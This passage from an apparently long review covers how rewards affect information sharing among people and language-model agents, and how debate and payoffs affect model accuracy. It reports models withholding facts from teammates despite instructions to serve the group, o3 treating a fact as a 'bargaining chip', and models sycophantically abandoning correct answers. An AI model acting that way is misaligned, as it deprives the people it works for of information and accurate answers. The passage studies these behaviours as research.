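The participants' behavior roughly matched the model's predictions. A medium bonus almost eliminated help but raised people's own effort by less than predicted. With a large bonus, both effort and sabotage were lower than predicted. The bonuses never raised total output, and the medium one sometimes lowered it. People seem more willing to stop helping rivals than to harm them.

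Help in this experiment meant effort, and passing on a fact usually takes much less. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about information sharing, although Dutcher and colleagues give sharing knowledge as an example of help. They also review earlier evidence from outside the laboratory. One study found that workers help each other less when promotion contests offer strong incentives. Another found indirect evidence that skilled workers at a garment factory became willing to help less skilled colleagues when the factory changed from individual to team pay.

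A bonus doesn't have to be a contest, however. In the earlier Alice and Bob example, a clue that raises Bob's accuracy by *g* earns Alice *g*/2 when the team reward is the average of their accuracies. If the employer adds a bonus equal to Alice's own accuracy, the clue still earns her *g*/2. If the bonus is a contest that pays *b* times the difference between her accuracy and Bob's, the clue earns her (½ − *b*) × *g*, which is zero when *b* is ½.

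The accuracy bonus makes Alice less willing to share when sharing takes time away from her own answer. With team pay alone, she shares if the clue helps Bob's accuracy more than sending it hurts hers, but with the bonus, it must help him more than three times as much as it hurts her. Berg and colleagues note that management researchers have come to think individual and collective rewards can complement each other. The calculation supports this view as long as sending messages takes little time from the sender's own work and the individual reward isn't a contest. Dutcher and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about contest bonuses, but they don't show what a bonus for individual accuracy would do.

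### Withholding that looks like cooperation

People can also withhold information when they have no money to gain by it. In *Keeping up appearances*, de Vreeze and Matschke (2017) studied people who felt at odds with their group. They told students at the University of Tübingen that they would join a group to search for treasure in a graveyard. Beforehand, each student said whether the university cafeteria should have a vegetarian day. The experimenters then told some students that the rest of their group agreed with them and others that it disagreed.

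The task was a version of Steinel and colleagues' game. Each student had 12 clues, three for each combination of public or private and important or unimportant. An important clue ruled out 64 graves and an unimportant one ruled out four. Students knew each clue's type and could share, withhold, distort or destroy it. Every student received €4 whether or not anyone found the treasure.

The table gives averages out of three clues:

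| Study | Students | Important private clues withheld: at odds with group | Important private clues withheld: in agreement | Important public clues shared: at odds with group | Important public clues shared: in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 97 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 75 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 1.97 | 1.40 |

Students at odds with their group withheld more of the important private clues in all three studies, with a pooled correlation of 0.31. In the third study they also shared more of the important public clues, which everyone already had, but the pooled difference across studies was not significant. A more reliable finding is that, of the four types of clue, these students shared important public clues the most and important private clues the least.

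A count of messages can therefore miss this kind of withholding. In the third study, students at odds with their group withheld 0.65 more of the important private clues than the others, but shared 0.57 more of the important public ones. A count of the important clues sent would have shown little difference, although the group lost information it couldn't get elsewhere. A better count would include only facts new to the recipient. De Vreeze and Matschke suggest directly asking members at odds with their group for the information that only they have.

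They believe these students were protecting their reputations, because groups tend to exclude members who openly harm them. In the third study, they also asked the students what they would have done if they hadn't depended on the others' information. Students at odds with their group said they would have treated the important public clues more destructively, for instance by distorting or destroying them, which supports this explanation. But the students never interacted with their groups, so the studies don't show whether real colleagues would have noticed.

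### Which human mechanisms could carry over to AI agents?

The payoffs in Berg and colleagues' tournament give any agent that responds to its expected reward the same reason to stay silent as a person, whether or not it resents its rival. The explanation that groups neglect private facts by chance also applies to software agents. If five agents read the same document and one of them also reads a log file, all five can bring up the document in discussion, but only one can bring up the log.

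Reciprocity depends on memory. People in tournaments kept sharing partly because they would meet the same partner again and remember what that partner had done. An AI agent that starts each task with no record of earlier ones can't reward or punish past behaviour. If it also tried only to maximise its own payoff, it would share less in such a tournament than Berg and colleagues' participants did, so human results could underestimate how much such an agent would withhold.

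Identification with a group is harder to transfer to AI agents, because it involves how people see themselves. A language model might imitate it if its prompt described hostile colleagues, but a designer could remove that effect by changing the prompt. Personas had a similar effect in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's game, where they moved small models away from the outcomes that their payoffs favoured.

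Fear of exclusion is also a human motive, but AI agents could learn the pattern that de Vreeze and Matschke observed without that fear or any concern for their reputations. If training rewarded agents for the number of facts they sent, they would get as much reward for repeating shared facts as for revealing private ones. In a contest, repetition would also be safer, since it gives a rival nothing new.

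Sharing can depend on how a system presents information as well as on the reward. In two experiments reported in *Information sharing as strategic behaviour*, Balau and Utz (2016) found that people shared more private information with a "push" display, which delivers information to users, than with a "pull" display, where users have to fetch it. The effect was strongest among people with pro-social motives, so a better display may mainly help those who are already willing to share.

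Past rewards can also influence people after the rewards change. Berg and colleagues cite one experiment in which cooperation persisted after a switch from team to individual rewards, and another in which uncooperative behaviour outlasted the competitive rewards that had produced it. In their own study, people who started with cooperative pay tended to share more in later cooperative rounds, but shared less in one of the two tournament versions. AI agents' habits from training could similarly persist when a prompt describes a new reward.

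## Do language-model agents withhold information from each other?

Before large language models became common, researchers were already studying how rewards affect what AI agents tell each other. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of small neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values for the items. The agents could send each other strings of symbols with no preset meaning. When each agent's reward depended only on its own items, the messages were mostly one repeated symbol, and the pairs earned 75% of the highest possible joint reward with messages and 77% without them. When both agents received the sum of the two rewards, they earned 99% with messages and 95% without. They had learned to use the channel, although most of the improvement came from the shared reward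 rather than the messages.

Those agents were dividing a fixed pool, so each had something to lose by revealing what it wanted. In much of the work people now give to AI agents, an agent loses almost nothing by sharing a fact.

### When sharing is free

Yadav and colleagues built a game around that situation and tested eight models, all from 2025. Ten copies of one model hold 100 pieces of information between them and play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can send unlimited messages, and they keep a copy of anything they send. An agent earns a notional $10,000 for each task it completes and nothing for answering requests, but the prompt instructs all agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

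A task takes two rounds, one to ask for the pieces and one to submit the result. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted completed 204. The table shows how much of that ceiling each model reached, first in the normal game and then with various changes:

| Model | Normal game | Software sends all requests | Software sends all replies | Prompt spells out each step | Agents earn a bonus for sharing |
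|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini did almost perfectly when the software answered requests on their behalf, so they understood the game. When they had to answer a steady stream of requests themselves, they completed less than a fifth of the possible tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered other agents' requests but was bad at asking for what it needed.

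Moderate withholding can greatly reduce performance here because each task needs four pieces of information. If agents answer 60% of requests, all four pieces arrive on the first attempt only 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time. In the normal game, o3 answered 60% of requests and reached 17% of the ceiling. But agents can ask again, and GPT-5 mini reached 39% of the ceiling although it answered only 45% of requests.

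Some of the withholding looks deliberate. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 private notes, which the agents wrote alongside their moves, for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5 mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a fact "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. A selfish agent might get more facts over 20 rounds by making its help conditional. But bargaining contradicts the instruction to maximise the group's revenue, and if every agent waits for the others to go first, the group gets little done.

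The notes don't explain o3-mini's results. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases, and its output fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17% when the software took over the requests. Automatic requests shouldn't have lowered its output if withholding were its only problem. In that version, the software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have coped badly with so many messages. It left 39% of its completed tasks unsubmitted. GPT-5 mini and o3 also left many tasks unsubmitted, so the low scores in that column overstate how much these models withheld.

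### What a small bonus changed

The bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, or 10% of the value of a task, raised o3's output by 191%. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 5%, well within the variation between runs. Since replies were free, even a tiny bonus satisfies the condition for sharing given earlier, so a purely self-interested agent should have answered every request. But o3 still answered only 69% of them, so indifference to its colleagues' results can't be the whole explanation.

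For every model except o3, a more detailed prompt worked better than the bonus. The prompt told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could. Most of these models apparently needed specific instructions on how to cooperate more than they needed a reward for it.

In another version, Yadav and colleagues hid the board showing each agent's earnings. Output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5 mini. The board may have made agents treat the game as a contest, but this version also removed system messages and the agents' earlier notes, so the cause is uncertain.

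The problem persisted in larger groups. With 20 agents, o3 reached only 18% of the maximum for that group size, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 20%. The paper's title, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, fits the comparison between o3 and the weaker o3-mini, but general ability had no clear relationship to output across the eight models.

In these experiments, some 2025 models withheld information even when they gained nothing directly by doing so and had instructions to help the group. The study doesn't compare individual with team rewards, because every agent had the same kind of individual payoff.

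### Facts that nobody thinks to mention

Agents in a hidden profile task, unlike those in the game above, don't know exactly which facts their colleagues want. Li and colleagues found that this can be enough to keep the facts hidden. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks, most for groups of four. Across 15 models, groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% in groups and 98% alone with all the facts.

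In one task, four agents have to choose between three places of refuge. The obvious choices are a city across a bridge and a town beyond a tunnel. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but neither looks decisive alone. They are complements in the sense used earlier, and an agent that knows only one has little reason to think it worth mentioning.

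Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to recognise that others may know things they haven't said. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, since the agents had no competing goals and nothing to gain by keeping quiet. The best evidence comes from changes to the discussion, which Li's team tested on 18 of the tasks:

| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 17% |
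| An extra agent summarises what the others have said | 24% | 71% |
| Agents follow a set procedure | 80% | 73% |
| Software adds all of an agent's facts to its first message | 93% | 98% |

The last row shows that the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. Under the set procedure, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the best evidence and remaining doubts before voting. The procedure didn't tell agents that they had different facts or require them to disclose everything.

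Telling agents that they hold different information only partly solves the problem. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups with ordinary cooperative instructions were right 20–24% of the time. Telling the agents that their information differed raised this to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. When each agent had all the facts from the start, the groups were right 73% of the time. An agent that knows it should share may still omit a fact that seems unimportant, or mention it only after the group has decided.

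Longer discussions didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Assigning one agent to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31% on the same three tasks. Disagreement can keep a discussion open but also disrupt a group that was already finding the answer.

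People did better than GPT-4.1 on those three tasks, though they also lost information. They were right 60% of the time when given all the facts and 39% after a discussion in which the facts were split among them. The size of the gap for AI agents depends heavily on the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 55% of the time on the full benchmark, but only 17% on the 18 tasks in the table. GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the tasks and helped select them, so comparisons between it and other models are less reliable.

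### Newer models and longer documents

In October 2026, Park and colleagues published results for eight models, including GPT-5.5, on their document-based team tasks. Teams succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often when the key facts were spread across agents than when one agent had them all. When the agents also had to find those facts in the documents, the success rate fell by a further 19.9 points.

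In a tax task, for example, one agent is either told that a man named George was paid $5,012 or has to find this fact in an excerpt. An agent that overlooks the fact can't share it, however cooperative the agent is, so neither gap directly measures withholding.

Some of the loss came from the questions agents received. In many of the experiments, a coordinating agent chose who would speak and asked them for something specific. When one agent held all but one of the key facts, a narrow question might draw out only part of what it knew. Almost every agent with a key fact spoke, so counting the speakers would not have revealed this problem. Park and colleagues replayed the discussions on 59 financial tasks with the same speakers in the same order, but replaced the coordinator's questions with a general invitation to contribute. With this change, coordinated teams no longer did clearly worse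 than teams that took turns when the facts were concentrated in one agent.

The length limit on messages also affected success. GPT-5.5 teams on two sets of legal tasks succeeded 55% of the time when each message could contain at most 32 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and 79% of the time when the limit was 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain. A tight limit forces an agent to leave out information even if it would otherwise share everything.

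Training can change these habits. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, only on the quality of the team's final decision. On one set of financial tasks, the share in which every agent spoke rose from 62% to 87%. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* instead rewards useful messages directly.

### When more information makes a group worse off

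Sharing more can make a team less successful. On 44 tax tasks, Park and colleagues gave one agent all but one of the key facts and some of the other agents only documents without key facts. The team succeeded 21% of the time when the final decision-maker read every message, and 69% when the experimenters removed the messages from agents that had no key facts. The evidence from the agents that had key facts was the same in both cases. Either the extra text distracted the decision-maker or some of it was misleading, and the experiment doesn't show which.

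Disclosure can also do harm when agents have opposing interests. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, told agents to maximise their own gains in trade, bargaining and auctions. The experimenters controlled what each agent knew about the others. In one condition, agents knew only how the others' values or costs ranked, and in another they knew the exact figures. The November 2026 study covered ten models, and the effect of the exact figures varied widely. The table gives total gains as a share of the maximum:

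| Setting | Model | Agents know rankings | Agents know exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

In a simple auction, knowing each other's exact figures can prevent a buyer and seller from making a deal. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and it costs the seller 40, so a sale creates a total gain of 40. They trade only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price. If neither knows the other's exact figure, the buyer might bid 65 and the seller ask 55, and they trade at 60. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid 45 while the seller asks for 75, so they don't trade and lose the whole gain.

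In trade, exact figures helped some agents find better exchanges. Erdogan and colleagues found that, with exact figures, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also more often demanded a larger share for themselves, even when this reduced the total. An agent that represents a buyer therefore has a good reason not to reveal the most its client would pay. That reason doesn't apply to a group looking for the cause of a computer failure, unless its members are also competing.

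Information about what others have done can spread bad behaviour as well as good. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play six repeated games and varied how many other agents' past actions each one could see. The agents couldn't send messages. Seeing more of the others' actions helped or made little difference in games where copying them served the group, but it tended to reduce the group's welfare in games where agents gained by free-riding or where too many agents crowded into the same place. In a game about contributing to a common pool, groups did best when agents couldn't see what other individual agents had done. The model is small and dates from 2024, so newer models might respond differently.

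### Changing the reward

*Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, November 2026) describes a simulated trading firm in which competition had only a small effect on withholding, and traders rarely withheld useful signals even under pressure. Two traders, both run by Llama 3.3 70B, each received a private signal about the market and could share it with the other. A founder set the pressure to outperform, from none to a threat to take money from whichever trader was last. When a fixed rule adjusted the traders' budgets according to their actual trades, adding any pressure raised the rate of withholding from 1.7% to 6.1%, but stronger pressure didn't clearly raise it further. When a manager divided the money instead, the rates were 3.3% without pressure and 4.1% with it, too close to show a difference.

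In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) directly compared individual and team rewards in training. They trained groups of four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Each agent received a private number between 1 and 99, and the group had to produce a sorted list of all four. The team reward gave every agent credit if at least one of them submitted the correct list, while the individual reward gave an agent credit only if its own list was correct. Both rewards included a small deduction from successful attempts based on how much text the agents had generated.

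| Result | Team reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that produced a correct list after training | 93% | 13% |
| Agents that read others' messages before sending their own number, late in training | 0.4% | 48% |
| Failed groups in which at least one agent never sent a message | 13% | 74% |

As the earlier formula predicts, agents under the individual reward learned to stay silent, since sending their own number could help only their teammates. If the others send theirs, a silent agent can complete the list while its teammates can't. Late in training, silent agents were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, so the individual reward reinforced silence. But groups with a silent agent succeeded less often, and every agent would have done better if all had shared.

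The agents' private reasoning contained almost no selfish plans. Agents that never sent a message mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their reasoning, and in nearly half of their turns they planned to send their number. Many started by reasoning at length, received a message before they had sent anything, and then spent their remaining turns on incoming messages. Of the two rewards, only the team reward corrected this habit.

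The training method may also have made the individual reward slightly competitive. It compared each agent's reward with the average for the 32 agents working on the same problem, including its three teammates. If sending a number enabled one teammate to answer correctly, the average rose by about 1/32 of a point, and the sender's reward fell slightly relative to it. In the earlier notation, *w* was slightly below zero instead of exactly zero.

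Jha and colleagues found no such difference on a second task, in which four copies of the slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B searched a maze for the exit. Groups did about equally well under either reward, and under the team reward they succeeded 19 percentage points more often with messages than without. Jha's team explains that any agent can find the exit alone, so reports of dead ends help each agent earn its own reward. This explanation is incomplete, because the search ended when the first agent reached the exit, and under the individual reward only that agent received credit, so a helpful report could lead a teammate to the reward instead. The agents had already learned from demonstrations to announce which branch they were searching and report dead ends, and they may have kept doing so under the individual reward out of habit. In the number task, the agents began without demonstrations.

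The comparison covers two simple tasks and very small models, with one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. Researchers also do not appear to have run an equivalent experiment in which they promise the leading models of late 2026 either an individual or a team reward in the prompt, then count the facts the models fail to share.

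## Does paying for correct answers improve debate among language models?

In most multi-agent debates, every model sees the whole question, so no model has private facts to withhold. The main danger is herding, where a model with the right answer may abandon it because its peers disagree. Rewarding correct answers seems like a natural remedy, and researchers have tried it both by promising models a reward in the prompt and by training them with one.

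### Answers, exchange and a vote

In the usual procedure, each model first answers alone and explains its reasoning. In each later round, it reads the others' responses and its own previous one, then answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the group's answer is the one most models give.

Suppose three models answer a question with two plausible options, and each is right 70% of the time. Model 1 answers X, while models 2 and 3 answer Y. If their errors are independent, the odds are 7 to 3 that Y is right, so model 1 should switch, although it will sometimes give up a right answer. If models 2 and 3 always make the same mistakes, their agreement counts as only one answer, so the odds are even and model 1 has no good reason to switch.

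Model 1's switch doesn't change the outcome of the vote, since Y was already winning two to one. But if X was right, the switch removes the only correct answer that the others could have adopted in the next round.

Researchers measure this by comparing changes from correct to incorrect with changes from incorrect to correct. Let *a* be the share of models that are right before an exchange, *v* the share of those that then become wrong, and *r* the share of wrong models that become right. The exchange changes average accuracy by

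(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *v*.

Accuracy falls by two percentage points if 80% of models start out right, *r* is 30% and *v* is 10%. Wrong models are three times as likely to change their answers as right ones, but there are four times as many right models.

### A payoff in the prompt

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this procedure on groups of three, with two rounds of exchange. They used GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in various combinations. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The table compares a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after the debate:

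| Group | Everyday reasoning | Exam questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
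| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Wynn's team tested ten groups of models. Debate made all ten worse at everyday reasoning and seven worse at exam questions, but six did better at maths. Each result averages five runs of 100 questions, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to give up a right answer when no other model shared it.

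The experimenters then borrowed an idea from political science, where paying people for correct answers makes their factual beliefs less partisan. They told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for any other, and that its goal was to maximise its total. The promise didn't significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, however many peers agreed with the model, and in many cases it increased them.

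Wynn and colleagues promised agents a payoff for their individual accuracy. They didn't test a promised payoff for the group's answer, so their result doesn't show which would work better.

### Why the promise may not work as an incentive

The original prompts for everyday reasoning and exam questions already included an instruction to answer "as accurately as possible", so the payoff added no new goal. The newer models that Belotti and colleagues tested alone in May 2026 averaged 68.1% without a promised bonus and 68.6% with one. Giving these models a human persona didn't make them respond to the bonus.

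Even a real incentive to be right might not stop models from copying each other, since a model that optimizes only for accuracy should follow peers that seem well informed, as in an information cascade. Wynn's team didn't test lower rewards for repeated answers, which would encourage independence more directly.

The debate prompt's wording may also have encouraged models to change their minds, since it asked for "an updated answer" or something very close to it with or without the payoff. The payoff version changed other phrases too, so the payoff may not have caused the extra changes from right to wrong answers. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger model might respond differently.

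### Conformity without a payoff

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem without changing the reward. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, they looked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with others, in debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They counted the debates that began in disagreement, with at least one model right, but did not end with every model right. On CommonsenseQA, this happened in 80–86% of debates between two models and 43–52% of debates among three.

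These numbers overstate conformity because they also count a debate as a failure when one model keeps its correct answer and the other keeps its wrong one. Better evidence comes from individual models. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the more GPT-5 mini rated a model as echoing its peers, the more often that model gave up correct answers, with a correlation of 0.90. But GPT-5 mini was looking for answers that had changed to match the others, so the two measures partly overlap.

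Yao and colleagues also told models how to treat their peers, on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two copies of Qwen did worst on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, but their accuracy varied only from 82.0% to 83.9% across all combinations of instructions. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations in any setting was 5.9 percentage points, in debates between Llama and Qwen on a harder set of exam questions. The instructions therefore had some effect, but comparing the extremes of dozens of combinations exaggerates it.

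Debate also gives models extra rounds of reasoning, which could improve their answers even if they didn't use each other's. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated the effect of extra reasoning from the effect of reading other answers. Ten copies of a model answered a question, revised their answers twice and voted. In the debate version, each copy read the other nine answers before revising. In the self-correction version, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third version, each copy read solutions to unrelated problems.

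| Task | Model | One copy, one attempt | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard MMLU questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Hard MMLU questions | Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Hard MMLU questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Maths with awkward numbers | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
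| Maths with awkward numbers | Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Maths with awkward numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, although Llama's differences could be chance. On the maths problems, Qwen and Llama did much better in debate than in a single attempt, but self-correction helped them at least as much. Debate also used two to three and a half times as much text. Ministral's 20.7% is less reliable evidence of conformity because its replies had a tight length limit. On the MMLU questions, a limit that tight meant the scoring program couldn't read most of its answers in debate.

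The debate prompt warned models that their peers might be wrong. On the hard MMLU questions, an average of 90% of the Qwen copies still agreed at the end, compared with 82% under self-correction. At least one copy had the right answer at the end of 74% of the debates, but the right answer won the vote in only 61%.

In these debates, 18.9% of wrong answers became right and 12.9% of right answers became wrong. At those rates, the formula above predicts that an exchange lowers average accuracy once more than 59% of models are right. Qwen was right 57% of the time on its first attempt, so debate could raise its accuracy only slightly, even before the vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna see the exchange as helpful and think the vote then undid the benefit.

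A model that gives in may still hold information that supports its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (October 2026) examined the internal activity of four models that had yielded to a unanimous majority and found that they still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Artificially strengthening that representation restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in Gemma, so a model can hold the information without it being enough to change what the model says.

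In the same study, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when it couldn't. A small change to what a model sees can therefore affect conformity far more than the promised payoff did in Wynn's experiment.

### When debate raises accuracy

Debate has produced large gains on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models puzzles in which they had to work out from players' statements whether each player always tells the truth, always lies or may do either. The models discussed one player at a time and could revise their answers about that player before moving on.

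| Players in the puzzle | Group right before debate | Group right after debate | Average model right before | Average model right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% | 35% | 77% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% | 27% | 56% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% | 23% | 45% |

These models also struggled to resist a majority. When most of the group was wrong about a player, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right role 34% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30% and one Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent only 4%. Groups still improved, and the relatively rare cases in which a wrong majority changed its mind contributed most to their accuracy.

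Puzzles may suit debate because a model can check an argument about one player against what the other players say, whereas a model that has misremembered a fact has no such check. This would also explain why Wynn's groups more often gained from debate in maths than in everyday reasoning. But Wu, Li and Li compared the models' final answers with their first attempts, not with what each model could have achieved by working through the players again on its own. The gains they measured therefore combine the effect of hearing other models with the effect of extra thinking.

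Voting can also produce gains that seem to come from discussion. Yao's groups of three Qwen models scored 72.1% on the harder exam questions, compared with 66.5% for one model, but a vote without discussion might also have raised the score. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports earlier work in which majority voting accounted for most of the gains from debate, while discussion alone did not raise expected accuracy.

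Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, made a fairer comparison by letting the voters spend more on extra answers. They used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Mistral Small 3.2, with 100 test questions per task:

| Task | Vote on three answers | Vote on many answers | Debate over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | 55.0% | 64.0% | 65.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 58.7% | 62.7% | 67.5% |
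| Hard exam questions | 60.7% | 66.2% | 63.7% |

Debate beat the simple vote on all three tasks, but a vote with more answers almost matched debate in maths and beat it on the exam questions. Debate's advantage was larger in science, although the voters there spent only 57% as much as the debaters. A different, all-Grok set of voters that spent 91% as much scored 63.3%.

### Training models to debate

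Training could teach models habits that the promise of a payoff doesn't. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small models to debate, mainly Phi-3-mini (3.4 billion parameters). A separate verifier model estimated the probability that each answer was right.

A model's reward for an answer combined the verifier's score for that answer with the average score of everyone's answers in later rounds. With one later round, and equal weight on the two rounds, the reward was

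½ × (score of own answer now) + ½ × (average score of all answers in the next round).

When two models debate, a quarter of this reward depends on the partner's next answer. Suppose a model offers an unfinished idea that lowers the score of its current answer by *c* and raises the partner's next score by *g*. If nothing else changes, its reward rises when *g*/2 exceeds *c*. In the last round there are no later answers to improve, so the reward depends only on the accuracy of the model's own answer.

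The trained models became better at using each other's answers. On school maths problems, groups trained on a language task went from 67.7% correct before any exchange to 72.0% after two exchanges, while groups of untrained models fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. In the reverse test, groups trained on maths rose from 48.2% to 50.7% on the language task, while untrained ones fell to 46.8%. Models trained on maths scored about the same as before when they answered alone, so the training hadn't simply taught them maths.

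Imitating successful debates didn't work as well. In the same study, a model trained to copy 1,280 of them had an accuracy after one exchange that was 11 percentage points lower than the original model's.

They also tested bonuses for particular kinds of revision and influence, each with an equal penalty for the opposite change. For example, a model that switched from wrong to right earned a bonus, and one that switched from right to wrong lost the same amount. The last two columns of the table give the share of changes to a right answer minus the share of changes to a wrong one, in the situation that each bonus covers:

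| Bonus for | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the right answer when the majority is right | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| Switching to the right answer when the majority is wrong | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Giving a right answer before the majority becomes right | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Giving a wrong answer before the majority becomes right | −2.3% | −2.0% |

These figures follow the paper's definitions, but its summary gives different ones. Park, Han and colleagues report a 2.57% improvement from the bonus for resisting a wrong majority, but recalculating it from their published rates shows no improvement. They also report a 17.2% improvement from rewarding useful wrong answers and a 1.32% decline from rewarding persuasion by models that were right. These last two percentages appear to come from swapped columns. With the columns corrected, both bonuses for influence helped slightly.

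Only the bonus for agreeing with a correct majority had a clear effect. When most peers were right, the share of answers that changed from right to wrong fell by about half, from 5.3% to 2.7%. The share that changed from wrong to right also fell slightly, from 22.9% to 21.9%. The bonus mainly taught models to keep right answers that most of their peers already shared, which is useful but doesn't solve the problem of a lone correct model facing a wrong majority.

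The bonuses for influence also have a weakness in principle, because they depend on whether the majority improved after a model spoke, not on whether the model caused the improvement. A model can earn credit for a wrong answer that the others ignored, or lose credit for a right answer if the others go wrong for unrelated reasons.

The same paper argues for training the models together. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time if it plays safe and 40% of the time if it offers an unfinished idea. If both members of a pair offer ideas, they are certain to be right in the next round. If a partner offers ideas with probability π, offering one pays when

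π × (1 − 0.6) ≥ 0.6 − 0.4,

so π must be at least ½. A model that trains with an unhelpful partner therefore learns to play safe. If both models are learning, each can become more willing to contribute as the other does. In simulations of longer games, pairs that adapted to each other cooperated much more than a model that adapted to a fixed partner.

These experiments show that training on correctness can improve debate among small models. They leave open whether an individual or a shared reward works better, because they varied the bonuses but not how much of the basic reward came from other models' answers.

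### Learning who should listen to whom

Developers can also leave the debaters unchanged and train separate programs to control the debate. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one controller to choose which peers' messages each model receives and another to adjust the randomness of each model's next answer. During a debate, both controllers work without access to the correct answers, using how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are.

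Both controllers receive a shared reward that depends on whether the group's final answer is correct. The method raised average accuracy for all three models in the table:

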